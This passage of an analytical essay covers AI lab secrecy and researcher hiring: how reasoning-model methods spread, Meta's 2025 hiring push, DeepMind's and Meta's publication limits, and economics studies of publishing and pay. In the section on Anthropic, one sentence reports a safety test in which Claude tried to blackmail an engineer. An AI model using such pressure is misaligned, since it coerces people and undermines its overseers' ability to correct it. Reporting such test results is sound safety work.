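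Departing staff could have spread the method before the release. Ten months is about as long as the earlier leak-time model predicted a secret shared by 50 people would last, so a leak in 2024 would not be surprising. But nobody has identified a researcher who took the method to one of OpenAI's competitors, and none of those competitors released a reasoning model of similar strength before OpenAI did. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals knew the method. If so, they had not learned it from a new employee or worked it out themselves by then.

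Distillation from o1 is also unlikely to be the main route. OpenAI hid the model's full chain of reasoning from users, so they could collect the final answers but not most of the steps behind them. The OpenAI outputs that DeepSeek allegedly used could have helped with other parts of the training, but DeepSeek would not have learned from them how to run the trial-and-error stage.

The release itself is the best explanation for the first wave, because it showed every lab what to try. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of the announcement. If so, Anthropic may already have had the people, the chips and a strong base model, and needed to know which experiment to run. Or it may have learned something earlier from a new employee, which nothing made public so far rules out.

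DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained its training method in January 2025, so later imitators could copy the method or distil the model directly. By then, a former OpenAI employee who knew only the basic method had lost most of their advantage, but one who knew which training tasks worked best, or what OpenAI was planning for o3, still knew things a rival could use.

The case therefore supports public release first, followed by papers and open weights. But the case may not be typical, because a release would reveal almost nothing about a method like the second pass. Rivals would have to discover it themselves or hire someone who knew about it.

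### What Meta got from its hiring

Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment on the value of other labs' staff. Meta was well behind its rivals when the campaign began, and it has since released a series of models that anyone can compare with theirs.

Meta's last model before the hiring campaign, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025 and scored 18 on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. A year later Meta released Muse Spark, the first product of its nine-month-old superintelligence lab. It scored 52, and only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did better, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). On Epoch AI's index, Muse Spark scored 155.1, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic had first reached two months earlier.

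The jump from 18 to 52 exaggerates the improvement, because Muse Spark was a reasoning model, unlike Llama 4 Maverick. By 2026 any competent lab could find out how to train a model to reason. Muse Spark was also weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools.

Meta then improved quickly. In July its next version was 9 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). By September, Meta's public version was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). A version available only to Meta's partners scored a point higher and had the best score of any model on a test of banking tasks. Artificial Analysis changed its scale during the year, so these gaps are only roughly comparable. But about fourteen months after the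 hiring began, Meta had caught up with all but one or two of its competitors.

It is harder to say how much of this the new staff achieved. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which announced the company's next models in October, credits larger base models and reports that Meta trained them at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Mertens and colleagues would predict that explanation. Meta also says it rebuilt its whole training system from first principles.

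Chips can't be the whole explanation, because Meta already had one of the world's largest supplies of them when Llama 4 disappointed. LabIndex reports that Muse Spark's developers could reach Llama 4 Maverick's level with a tenth of the compute, though only Meta has the records to check this. At the eight-month halving rate used earlier, a year of ordinary progress would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.8. The newcomers, the reorganisation and fixing whatever went wrong with Llama 4 would together account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. That is equivalent to about nine months of compute growth at a fivefold annual rate.

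The hiring probably helped Meta a good deal, but that doesn't mean the newcomers brought secrets. People who have trained several frontier models know how to organise the work and which problems to take seriously, and Californian law lets them use that skill at any employer. If Meta had mainly needed a few secret techniques, it could have added them to its existing system within months. Instead, it rebuilt the system completely and took nine months to release a first model, which looks more like the work of experienced people starting again.

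Other companies also got close without hiring a team away from their rivals. In September the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had a model, GLM-5.3, that scored 60 on the index where Meta's public model scored 61. Z.ai has far less compute than Meta and did not hire from American labs on a comparable scale. GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber tests, so its overall score may overstate its ability. Still, Meta could probably have reached a similar overall score more cheaply by relying on papers, open models and its own staff.

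Google's results are some evidence against judging a lab by the people it loses. Its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a few months after Shazeer, Jumper and Dean announced that they were leaving. But they had probably contributed to the model before they left, so any harm from their departure would appear in later models.

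## What studies show about publishing, hiring and pay

A lab that stops its researchers from publishing may lose good recruits, or it may only have to pay them a little more. Economists have tried to measure how much pay people in other sciences give up for a job that lets them publish. Two large studies from 2026 follow AI researchers, but most of their data predate the current competition between frontier labs.

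### What biologists gave up in pay

Comparing the salaries of scientists who can publish with those of scientists who can't is misleading, because the scientists may differ in ability. Suppose a very good biologist is offered $130,000 by a secretive company and $120,000 by one that allows papers, while a less impressive biologist is offered $100,000 and $90,000 by similar companies. Each would have to give up $10,000 to publish. But if the first takes the job that allows papers and the second takes the secretive one, a salary survey would show the company that allows papers paying $20,000 more.

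Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Many postdoctoral biologists receive several offers before accepting one, so Stern could hold constant employers' opinion of each biologist's ability. Employers that allowed open science tended to offer the same biologist lower pay, even when Stern excluded university jobs. The result depended heavily on comparing offers to the same person, as the example above suggests it should.

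These were real job offers, so they are better evidence than opinions about publishing. But a company that allows papers may also give its scientists more say over what they work on, and some of them may have accepted lower pay for that. None of the scientists worked on AI.

### Some scientists hardly care

Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. The extra pay they wanted for giving up papers varied widely, which an average would hide. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some seemed to see it as a burden. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates across science and engineering about the same choice and found that some were unwilling to give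 up publishing. Neither study was about AI specialists.

Researchers differ in how much they mind not publishing, so a secretive employer can start by hiring those who mind least. Suppose there are 100 suitable researchers. Forty would give up publishing for no extra pay, another 40 want an extra $50,000 a year, and the last 20 want an extra $500,000. A secretive lab that needs only a few dozen people, such as SSI, could fill its jobs without paying extra. If secretive labs together want 70 people and pay everyone the same, they have to offer each an extra $50,000, or $3.5 million a year in total. If they want 90, the total rises to $45 million, or $7 million if they can find out what each person wants and pay only that.

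So the extra pay that secrecy requires probably rose when most leading labs became secretive at about the same time. It may still be low by their standards, since even the extra $500,000 in the example is small compared with what Meta offered researchers in 2025.

But the scientists who mind secrecy most may also be the most capable. In *The Price of Silence*, more capable scientists wanted more money to give up publishing because they cared more about it. Sauermann and Roach concluded that companies were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. This is the best support so far for Bostrom's guess that the most capable young researchers care most about openness.

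The survey's findings may not carry over to frontier AI labs. Companies that employed life scientists normally let them publish, so a top biologist who disliked secrecy had a choice of employers that few frontier AI researchers now have. The respondents were also considering hypothetical jobs, so they could say they would turn one down without giving up a real offer.

Scientists' reasons for wanting to publish also affected how much extra pay they asked for, even among those who valued publishing equally. Sauermann and Roach suggest that someone who publishes mainly to impress future employers may accept less pay today, but will want more later or leave. A lab that allows papers to save on salaries might therefore save very little on such a person. Someone who mainly wants recognition from other scientists might accept patents instead of papers, but someone who wants to share knowledge for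 its own sake probably wouldn't.

People also choose where to apply. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry had less of a "taste for science" than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources. At a frontier lab, the main resource is computing power. If AI researchers are similar, many of those who apply to such a lab have already accepted that they will publish fewer papers.

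### Following 18,000 conference authors

The most prestigious computer science papers usually appear at conferences, not in journals. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) reconstructed the careers of about 150,000 people by matching authors from 89 computer science conferences to their online professional profiles. They then examined who went to work for six "top firms": Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM.

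These companies hire a growing share of new researchers. Three years after finishing a doctorate in 2005, about 5% of graduates worked for one of the six companies, and 26% were on the tenure track, the route to a permanent university post. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%. Each AI paper published before graduating was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of a first job at a top firm, or about 7% more than average. Papers in other areas of computer science were instead associated with a higher chance of a university job.

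This doesn't show that the papers got anyone hired, because students who already want to work at Google may choose to write AI papers. Ideally, an economist would accept papers at random and see what happened to their authors. Miserocchi and colleagues looked for something close to that at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, which publishes every submission with its referees' reports and final decision.

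At ICLR, three or four referees usually score each paper from 1 to 10, and an editor decides. A 6 means the referee would only just accept the paper. Editors took more than 80% of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5, but outcomes between those scores were hard to predict. Another leading conference, NeurIPS, tested its consistency in 2014 and found that a second editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Luck therefore plays a large part in which of two similar authors gets published.

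Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. The accepted authors had better papers on average, and more of them already worked at a top firm. The economists therefore excluded everyone who was at a top firm the year before the conference, then weighted the rejected authors so that as a group they resembled the accepted ones.

The weight depends on p, an author's estimated chance of acceptance given their age, education, earlier papers, earlier jobs and referees' scores. Each rejected author counts as p/(1 − p) people, so one who had an 80% chance counts as four people and one who had a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. Before weighting, the most common score on a paper averaged 6.31 for accepted authors and 4.00 for rejected ones. After weighting, it averaged 6.31 for both.

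They then compared how employment changed in the two groups from before the conference to after it, much as Marx and colleagues compared Michigan with other states.

Having a paper accepted raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. Even without the weights, the rise over three years was 2.4 points, about 1.5 times the rate at which rejected authors moved.

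Having a paper accepted helped students and postdocs most, making them 1.8 percentage points more likely to be at a top firm in the year of the conference and 9.4 points more likely three years later. The effect was about 2 points for people with other university jobs and around 5 points for staff of smaller companies, though the estimate for company staff is less certain.

The lasting gain at top firms came almost entirely from male students and postdocs. For women at the same stage, acceptance raised the chance of a tenure-track job within one to two years by about 7 percentage points, but didn't produce a lasting increase in their chance of working at a top firm. The results for women are less precise because this part of the study included only 728 women, compared with 2,354 men.

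### What the comparison can and can't isolate

The weights balance only what the economists could measure. An editor and a recruiter may both notice that one of two papers with the same scores is more original. The estimated effect of acceptance would then include the effect of the author's originality. After weighting, rejected papers still averaged 0.38 points lower than accepted ones, because the method matched each paper's most common and lowest scores but not its average. As a check, Miserocchi and colleagues matched 1,263 accepted authors one to one with similar rejected authors. The results were noisier but about the same size.

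Authors write their own online profiles and might be more likely to update them after a new paper. This probably explains little of the difference, however, because accepted authors were no more likely to list a full-time job.

Some of the effect also comes from attending the conference. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to meet authors. Among students and postdocs, acceptance raised the chance of joining a sponsor outside the top six by about 1 percentage point within a year. It did not raise the chance of joining companies that sponsored ICLR only the year before or the year after, which suggests that the increase came from meeting recruiters in person.

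For a frontier lab deciding whether to let its staff publish, the study's biggest limitation is that ICLR also put the rejected papers online, so anyone could read both groups' methods. Accepted authors gained the approval of experts and a place at the conference. The study therefore measures how much that approval is worth to someone looking for a job, not how much researchers value the freedom to disclose what they know.

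OpenAI and Anthropic also aren't among the six companies, so an author who joined OpenAI in 2021 counts as someone who didn't move to a top firm. Most of the AI papers in the data were written before large language models became dominant in the field.

### Fewer papers after the move

Miserocchi and colleagues also compared the publications of researchers who joined a top firm with those of researchers who took a tenure-track job, from five years before the move to five years after. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked a large database of papers to US Census data on jobs and earnings to follow the careers of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, and compared those who left universities for industry with those who moved between universities.

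| | Miserocchi and colleagues | Akcigit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the researchers went | Six large technology companies | Any employer outside universities |
| Comparison group | People who took tenure-track jobs | People who moved between universities |
| Time after the move | Five years | Three years |
| Change in papers per year | 57% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Change in AI papers per year | 46% fewer | Not measured separately |
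| Change in patents per year | Not measured | 530% more |

Both studies compare people who changed jobs with others who changed jobs, which is fairer than comparing them with people who stayed. The results are also similar across two separate sets of records. The evidence is therefore strong that researchers publish much less after joining a company.

The exact size of the drop is less certain, because people who later joined top firms had been publishing more and more AI papers before they left. The 46% estimate is too high if they were hurrying papers out to get hired, since their output would have fallen anyway, and too low if their output would have kept rising. With that caveat, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the moves result in about 1,050 fewer public AI papers a year, and nearly 2,000 fewer in other areas of computer science.

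Researchers who joined a top firm became more likely to write an AI paper that ranked in the top tenth by citations, even though they became about 10 percentage points less likely to write anything that other people cited at all. They may therefore have spread considerably more than half as much useful knowledge as before, despite publishing half as many papers.

The job moves behind these figures happened too early to show the effect of publication bans. Miserocchi and colleagues needed five years of data after each move and their records end in 2023, so the moves they studied happened by 2018. Akcigit and colleagues used moves between 2004 and 2018. At that time Google and Facebook were still attracting academics partly by letting them publish. Researchers who moved published less anyway, perhaps because they spent their time on products or because they no longer needed papers to get tenure.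 The drop may be much larger for researchers who joined a frontier lab in 2025.

The rise in patents looks enormous partly because AI researchers at universities rarely patent anything. In a given year, researchers who moved to industry were only 6 percentage points more likely to patent something than those who moved between universities, but 30 points less likely to publish a paper.

Akcigit and colleagues describe this as a shift from open science to proprietary innovation. Patents still disclose knowledge, however, because the company has to explain how the invention works. US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing. A rival that is only a few months behind would usually have found the idea, or something better, by then. Patents could therefore give a lab's researchers some public credit without much reducing its lead, but they would be no use for a method that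 the lab wants to hide for years.

### What companies paid

In the same Census records, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The best-paid 1% in universities went from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew from roughly $294,000 to $1.5 million. The true gap was probably larger, because these figures include shares and options that people had cashed in or fully earned, but not options they still held.

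The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, though most stayed at universities. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Among researchers under 40, the increase in moves after 2017 was to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 staff. Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of that increase may just reflect Google entering this age group.

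Young, highly cited researchers were especially likely to move to industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two quite extreme groups and doesn't separate the effect of youth from that of citations.

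Three years after leaving, AI researchers who went into industry earned 63% more than those who had moved between universities, and they published 65% less. We can't simply treat the extra pay as compensation for publishing less, because scientists in general also got a 23% premium for going into industry, and companies were bidding for AI skills that they would have wanted whatever the rules on papers. To measure that compensation, we would need to know what the same people could have earned at a company that let them publish more. Stern had this information for biologists, but Akcigit and colleagues did not have it for AI researchers.

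For most of this period, the biggest companies offered researchers much more money than universities did and also let them publish, so researchers didn't have to choose between the two. The data on pay end before leading companies took away much of the freedom to publish, so they don't show how researchers reacted.

Some academics avoided the choice by taking a second job. The share of university AI researchers with more than one employer rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the real figure is probably higher because the records miss most consulting. A professor who works part-time for a company can go on publishing from the university, though the company will want to control what those papers include.

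### How much companies still publish

Companies still publish research. More than 45% of papers at AI conferences have at least one author from industry, according to Miserocchi and colleagues. That figure includes papers where all the other authors are professors.

Companies publish fewer AI papers per researcher than universities do, and the gap has grown. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over roughly the same period. We can estimate from these shares that the average university researcher wrote about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher at the start of the period and about 4.5 times as many at the end.

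None of these counts shows whether a paper contains anything a rival would want. A lab could look very open in a database of papers by publishing a hundred a year on testing models for bias, yet never mention the "second pass" trick that cut its training costs by a quarter.

In December 2025, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that the AI industry was withholding key information about its models. Some of that information, such as what data a model was trained on, would help outsiders judge the model and help competitors copy it. A company can also withhold it for legal or commercial reasons unrelated to leaks.

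### Papers written somewhere else

The ICLR results are good evidence that large technology companies use papers to find people, but they don't show that a company has to let those people keep publishing. Most of the effect came from students and postdocs, who had usually written their papers at universities. Companies could therefore find them through those papers without having to reveal any company methods.

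A frontier lab today can likewise recruit a doctoral student because of their excellent papers and then forbid them to publish more. The student may object, and surveys of life scientists suggest that the best students will object most. But the economists who studied ICLR didn't ask its authors whether they would have accepted a job that barred them from publishing.

Secretive labs can judge candidates by their papers only while researchers elsewhere are publishing. If most of the good young researchers join such labs straight after their first degree, recruiters will have fewer papers to judge them by and would have to rely more on interviews, trial projects and the opinions of friends, which favour people who already know someone at the lab.

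The larger set of 150,000 careers gives some idea of how much papers help rivals recruit a company's staff. Each year, about 1.5% of researchers at companies outside the top six moved to one of the six. Publishing an AI paper was associated with an increase of 1.5 percentage points, roughly doubling the rate. This correlation doesn't show that publishing caused the moves, since ambitious people may both write more papers and change jobs more often.

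For researchers already at one of the six, publishing an AI paper made almost no difference to whether they were still at a top firm the next year. This gives a large company limited reassurance about leaks, because someone who moved from Google to Meta would count as having stayed, and such a move could carry a secret to a competitor.

A better test would repeat Stern's comparison using AI researchers who have offers from two frontier labs, one of which lets them publish more. It would need a lab with clearly looser publishing rules than its rivals, and researchers willing to disclose the offers they turned down. The labs' recruiters already have some of this information, since candidates often tell them which other offers they have and why they said no.

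## Whether publication limits drove researchers out of Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta used to attract researchers partly by letting them publish. Both tightened their publication rules in 2025, and both have since lost famous people. An outsider can compare what staff did before and after the rules changed, but both companies changed a great deal else at about the same time.

### What DeepMind's rules say

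Google started limiting papers in February 2023, two years before the change that made the news. Three months after ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean told Google's AI staff to hold off sharing their work with outsiders, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Until then Dean had run the department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Researchers could now release a paper only after Google had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Google was worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

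In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. According to a summary of the report, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some generative AI papers that the lab considers strategic have to wait six months, and researchers need several people's approval to publish. DeepMind blocks other papers completely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these include papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models, papers that compare Gemini unfavourably with competitors, and some papers that reveal weaknesses in other companies' AI, which DeepMind feared would look hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* identifies OpenAI as one of those companies.

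The embargo could help protect a lead, much as a six-month wait between jobs does. Blocking an unflattering comparison protects Google's reputation, but it seems less likely to protect a lead, because OpenAI can test Gemini for itself.

An embargo delays a researcher's paper and can also deprive them of credit for being first. If other labs independently found half of all such results within six months, an author who had to wait six months would lose the credit about half the time.

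Nolan reports that DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. But one staff member told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing is "a career killer for a researcher", and ITdaily reports that some people left directly because of the rules.

This is the only direct evidence that the rules drove anyone out of DeepMind. It is good evidence that somebody left because of them, but it doesn't show how many did. Former staff who agree to talk to a newspaper about publishing probably care about it more than most of their colleagues.

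### Whether departures rose afterwards

DeepMind's hiring and retention got worse as its publication rules got tighter, and Zeki suggests that the rules weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research. If the rules caused the decline, most of it should have come after them.

The published figures can't show whether publication limits drove researchers out. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023 and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, with no figure in between. If the ratio fell by the same amount every quarter, it had fallen to about 6 when the Financial Times published its report, so most of the decline came before the report. But if the ratio stayed at 12 until then, all of the decline came afterwards.

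Other evidence suggests that some researchers began leaving earlier. SignalFire published its lopsided count of moves between DeepMind and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, so most of those moves must have happened before the report on the embargo. Fortune (2025) names two former Google researchers, Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby, who had joined Anthropic by then. But DeepMind may have applied the embargo for some time before a newspaper described it, and the 2023 limits were certainly in force.

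Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent*, a press release from 30 April 2025, predicted that Google's concentration of talent would lead to dominance in language models. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* quotes Zeki's forecast that Google would have "the dominant share of top LLM developers". So after two years of Dean's limits, Google still seemed to have plenty of the people those limits affected most. It might already have been losing them, though, since a lab can have the most specialists in the world and still be getting worse at keeping them.

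Zeki's strongest figure is the fall in DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Part of this fall is due to other companies hiring more. Zeki found that hiring across the industry grew by 23% a year. If the region grew at that rate, 100 hires in the first period would have become about 186 in the second, and DeepMind's hires would have gone from 49 to about 35, a fall of less than a third.

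The two companies that gained most from this in the region were Mistral, which releases the weights of many of its models, and Anthropic, which doesn't. Anthropic's gains suggest that recruits may not have been looking mainly for openness.

People who left DeepMind made similar choices. Zeki found that 60% of them went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. According to a 2026 Stanford report cited by Bratton, a reporter at The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI, like Google, no longer disclose their training software, compute or dataset sizes. A language-model researcher who moved to either company to publish training methods would have been disappointed. The other 40% may include people who went somewhere more open.

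The pattern by field fits Zeki's suggestion better. DeepMind has lost ground in language models and computer vision and gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science, which the embargo on generative AI should affect less. But rival labs were also bidding hardest for language-model specialists, so their offers would have produced much the same pattern without the embargo.

### Scarce chips

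Former DeepMind researchers often complain about computing power. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Gemini couldn't tell, and neither could rival models. Dai wanted to fix this but concluded that he would never get enough chips at Google, so he left to found a start-up, Elorian. His account appears in *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by The Star.

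Before Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind in 2023, each Brain researcher had credits to spend on chips, at prices that rose and fell with demand. Colleagues used one another's credits during holidays or overnight. Google still has a pool of chips for individual researchers, but the pool shrinks whenever the company trains a big model. In 2024 one large run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and some people gave up on their projects. Dai says people who want more chips now tend to pick short-term questions that might improve the next Gemini.

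Google Cloud also sells chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own researchers. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, which summarises a CNBC report, Google plans how to divide its chips years ahead, but priorities can change with little notice. Google says its process balances customers' needs with long-term research.

Researchers may care less about how much computing power they have than about who controls it. DeepMind offered Anna Goldie more computing power to stay, but she left and co-founded Ricursive Intelligence. She says the company has secured about as much as Google had offered her, and that she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

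The chip shortage was real, although most of the people in the Bloomberg article now run start-ups, and a lack of chips at Google is a better reason to give investors for leaving than wanting to own a company. Some of the complaints also predate the 2025 rules. Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024, partly because he thought Google was spending too little compute on post-training. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, says some researchers at the top labs work on language models because they won't get chips for anything else.

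### The turn to Gemini

DeepMind's researchers also lost some of their freedom to choose what to work on. A former engineer told Nolan, "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," and said Google then suddenly asked them to build products. Former employees had already told Sifted after the 2023 merger that they weren't sure what would happen to research with no obvious commercial use.

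The AlphaFold team is the best-known case. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the researchers behind its protein papers to other projects over the previous year. Some now work on science systems built around Gemini, others on nuclear fusion or genomics. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, DeepMind's head of science, Pushmeet Kohli, said the lab had spent nine years organising its work around "grand challenges" with concrete goals, but that "the strategy has evolved". John Jumper and Jonas Adler had joined a group trying to improve Gemini's coding a few months before they left for Anthropic. Any lab would probably have kept the details of that work secret, so the 2025 publication rules are a weak explanation for their departure.

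Outside scientists weren't surprised that the AlphaFold team broke up. The Harvard biologist Debora Marks asked in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" DeepMind said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

The team's departure rate was also not high for DeepMind. Zeki counted 13 departures among the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors over the five years since it came out in 2021. That is about 11% a year, slightly below the lowest of the earlier estimates for DeepMind as a whole. The Financial Times found that nearly a quarter of the AlphaFold papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. The two counts cover different groups of authors and may also differ in how they treat people who moved to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug company.

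### Morale, shares and silence

Nolan asked three current and two former DeepMind employees about the departures. They blamed rivals' offers of cash and shares, poor morale and frustration at being behind. They did not blame the publication rules, which came up because of Zeki. Five people are a small sample, but they had the chance to mention the rules.

Morale was bad by the summer of 2026. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and some people at Google told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. Nolan also heard complaints that Demis Hassabis was rarely seen around the Gemini team. In May, staff in London had begun trying to form a union. That campaign goes back to February 2025, when Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Someone who resigned in disgust that summer could have been objecting to the weapons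 decision, the embargo or both.

Jeff Dean's departure shows how hard these motives are to read. Dean announced the 2023 limits on papers, then left in August 2026 to work on scientific discovery. He explained that outside a public company he might make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Those decisions might include publishing more, but he could equally have meant working on science that isn't profitable.

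People who leave may also be reluctant to give their real reasons. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many DeepMind staff in London had to sign agreements not to criticise the company to be hired. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed its contracts for new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (November 2026). Even so, a researcher who signed one of the old contracts may feel safer talking about an exciting new start-up than about a paper that Google blocked. Public explanations could therefore understate how much the publication limits mattered.

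The causes also overlap. When DeepMind moves a researcher onto Gemini, that person may lose their old project and their chips and come under the embargo in the same month. Still, the publication limits were probably a minor cause for most leavers. Researchers were already moving to Anthropic before the Financial Times reported the limits, most leavers chose other secretive labs, and the staff who talked to Nolan had other complaints.

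### Meta's research group

Meta's research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), which Yann LeCun co-founded in 2013, became known for sharing its work, including PyTorch, software that much of the AI industry uses to train models. In the autumn of 2025, Meta began requiring an additional review of the group's work before publication. Six people told The Information, which first reported the change, that members of FAIR saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pressing the group to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

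Meta denied that it had prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. The denial can be true even if the staff were right to complain, because a review can delay a paper or remove its most useful details without blocking its publication. Nobody outside Meta knows how many papers the review has delayed.

LeCun was upset enough about Meta's new publication rules to tell colleagues in September that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist. His reaction was consistent with his criticism of Apple's secrecy in 2016. But according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, he was also reacting to the choice of Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group.

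In November LeCun announced that he would leave Meta to start a company that works on world models, AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He had long doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI, while Mark Zuckerberg was spending billions on them. Even if Meta had dropped the extra review, LeCun would still have been working for a company committed to an approach he rejected.

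It is hard to tell whether publication limits drove researchers out of FAIR, because Meta changed so much else that year. Joëlle Pineau, who led its AI research, announced in April that she was leaving, months before the new review. Over the summer Meta put newcomers in charge of its AI work and paid some recruits enormous sums, which annoyed longtime employees. In October it cut about 600 jobs across its AI groups, including some at FAIR. A rise in resignations that winter could have come from any of these.

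The people Meta hired may also have cared less about publishing than the researchers who were unhappy with the limits. Many of its best-known recruits in 2025 came from OpenAI, which already published little about its methods, so they were unlikely to turn Meta down over secrecy. A company can lose the researchers who most want to publish and still fill their jobs, though the new hires may be good at different things. FAIR's researchers had more freedom to work on ideas that might take ten years to become useful, and Meta's recent success with its Muse models doesn't show whether the company will need that work.

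### Resignations at OpenAI

At OpenAI, people have resigned over restrictions on publishing findings that would not have helped competitors technically. Tom Cunningham, an economist who studied the effects of AI, left in September 2025 after becoming frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on a WIRED report. At least one other team member also left.

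Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, partly because he felt its limits had made it too hard to publish on all the policy topics he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company.

Both people gave publishing as a reason, which is clearer evidence than there is for Jumper or Shazeer. But neither of these two people trained models. A study of how many jobs AI might replace can embarrass a lab, but it won't help a rival train a better model. If OpenAI loses economists because it holds back such studies, it loses them without protecting its technical lead. The same applies to DeepMind when it blocks a paper that makes Gemini look bad.

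### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has been the most successful of the labs at hiring and keeping people, even though it is secretive about how it trains its models. It publishes much more about safety, including tests in which its models behave badly, and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2025, for example, it reported that Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. Under its reported rules, DeepMind might well have blocked an equally unflattering paper about Gemini.

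Anthropic's dividing line isn't perfectly neat. In 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles by having the model criticise its own answers. This was safety research, but the method also helps developers make a useful chatbot with less human labour.

This policy gives some researchers most of what they want without much reducing the company's lead. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 30 of whom work on safety, and 20 of the 100 would leave if they couldn't publish. Publishing the safety work would keep only six of those 20 if they are spread evenly across the lab, but it would keep 15 if 15 of them work on safety. The second case seems more likely at Anthropic, because people who join a lab to make AI safer usually want other labs to use their findings.

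Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic publishes a lot in Leike's field, but he complained when he left that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Many researchers may care more about what a company does with their work than about whether they can publish it.

Selective publishing also can't explain why people such as Andrej Karpathy join Anthropic to work on pretraining, since they can't publish their methods. Anthropic's hiring record therefore shows that a lab can recruit very well while hiding its training methods. It doesn't show whether Anthropic could have recruited as well without publishing its safety work, since it has never tried.

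### What would settle the question

The most obvious test is to compare departures by field before and after a rule change. The figures below are invented and cover two labs, one that embargoes papers about language models and one that keeps its rules the same.

| Group | Left in the year before | Left in the year after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with the embargo, language models | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
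| Lab with the embargo, robotics | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Lab without it, language models | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
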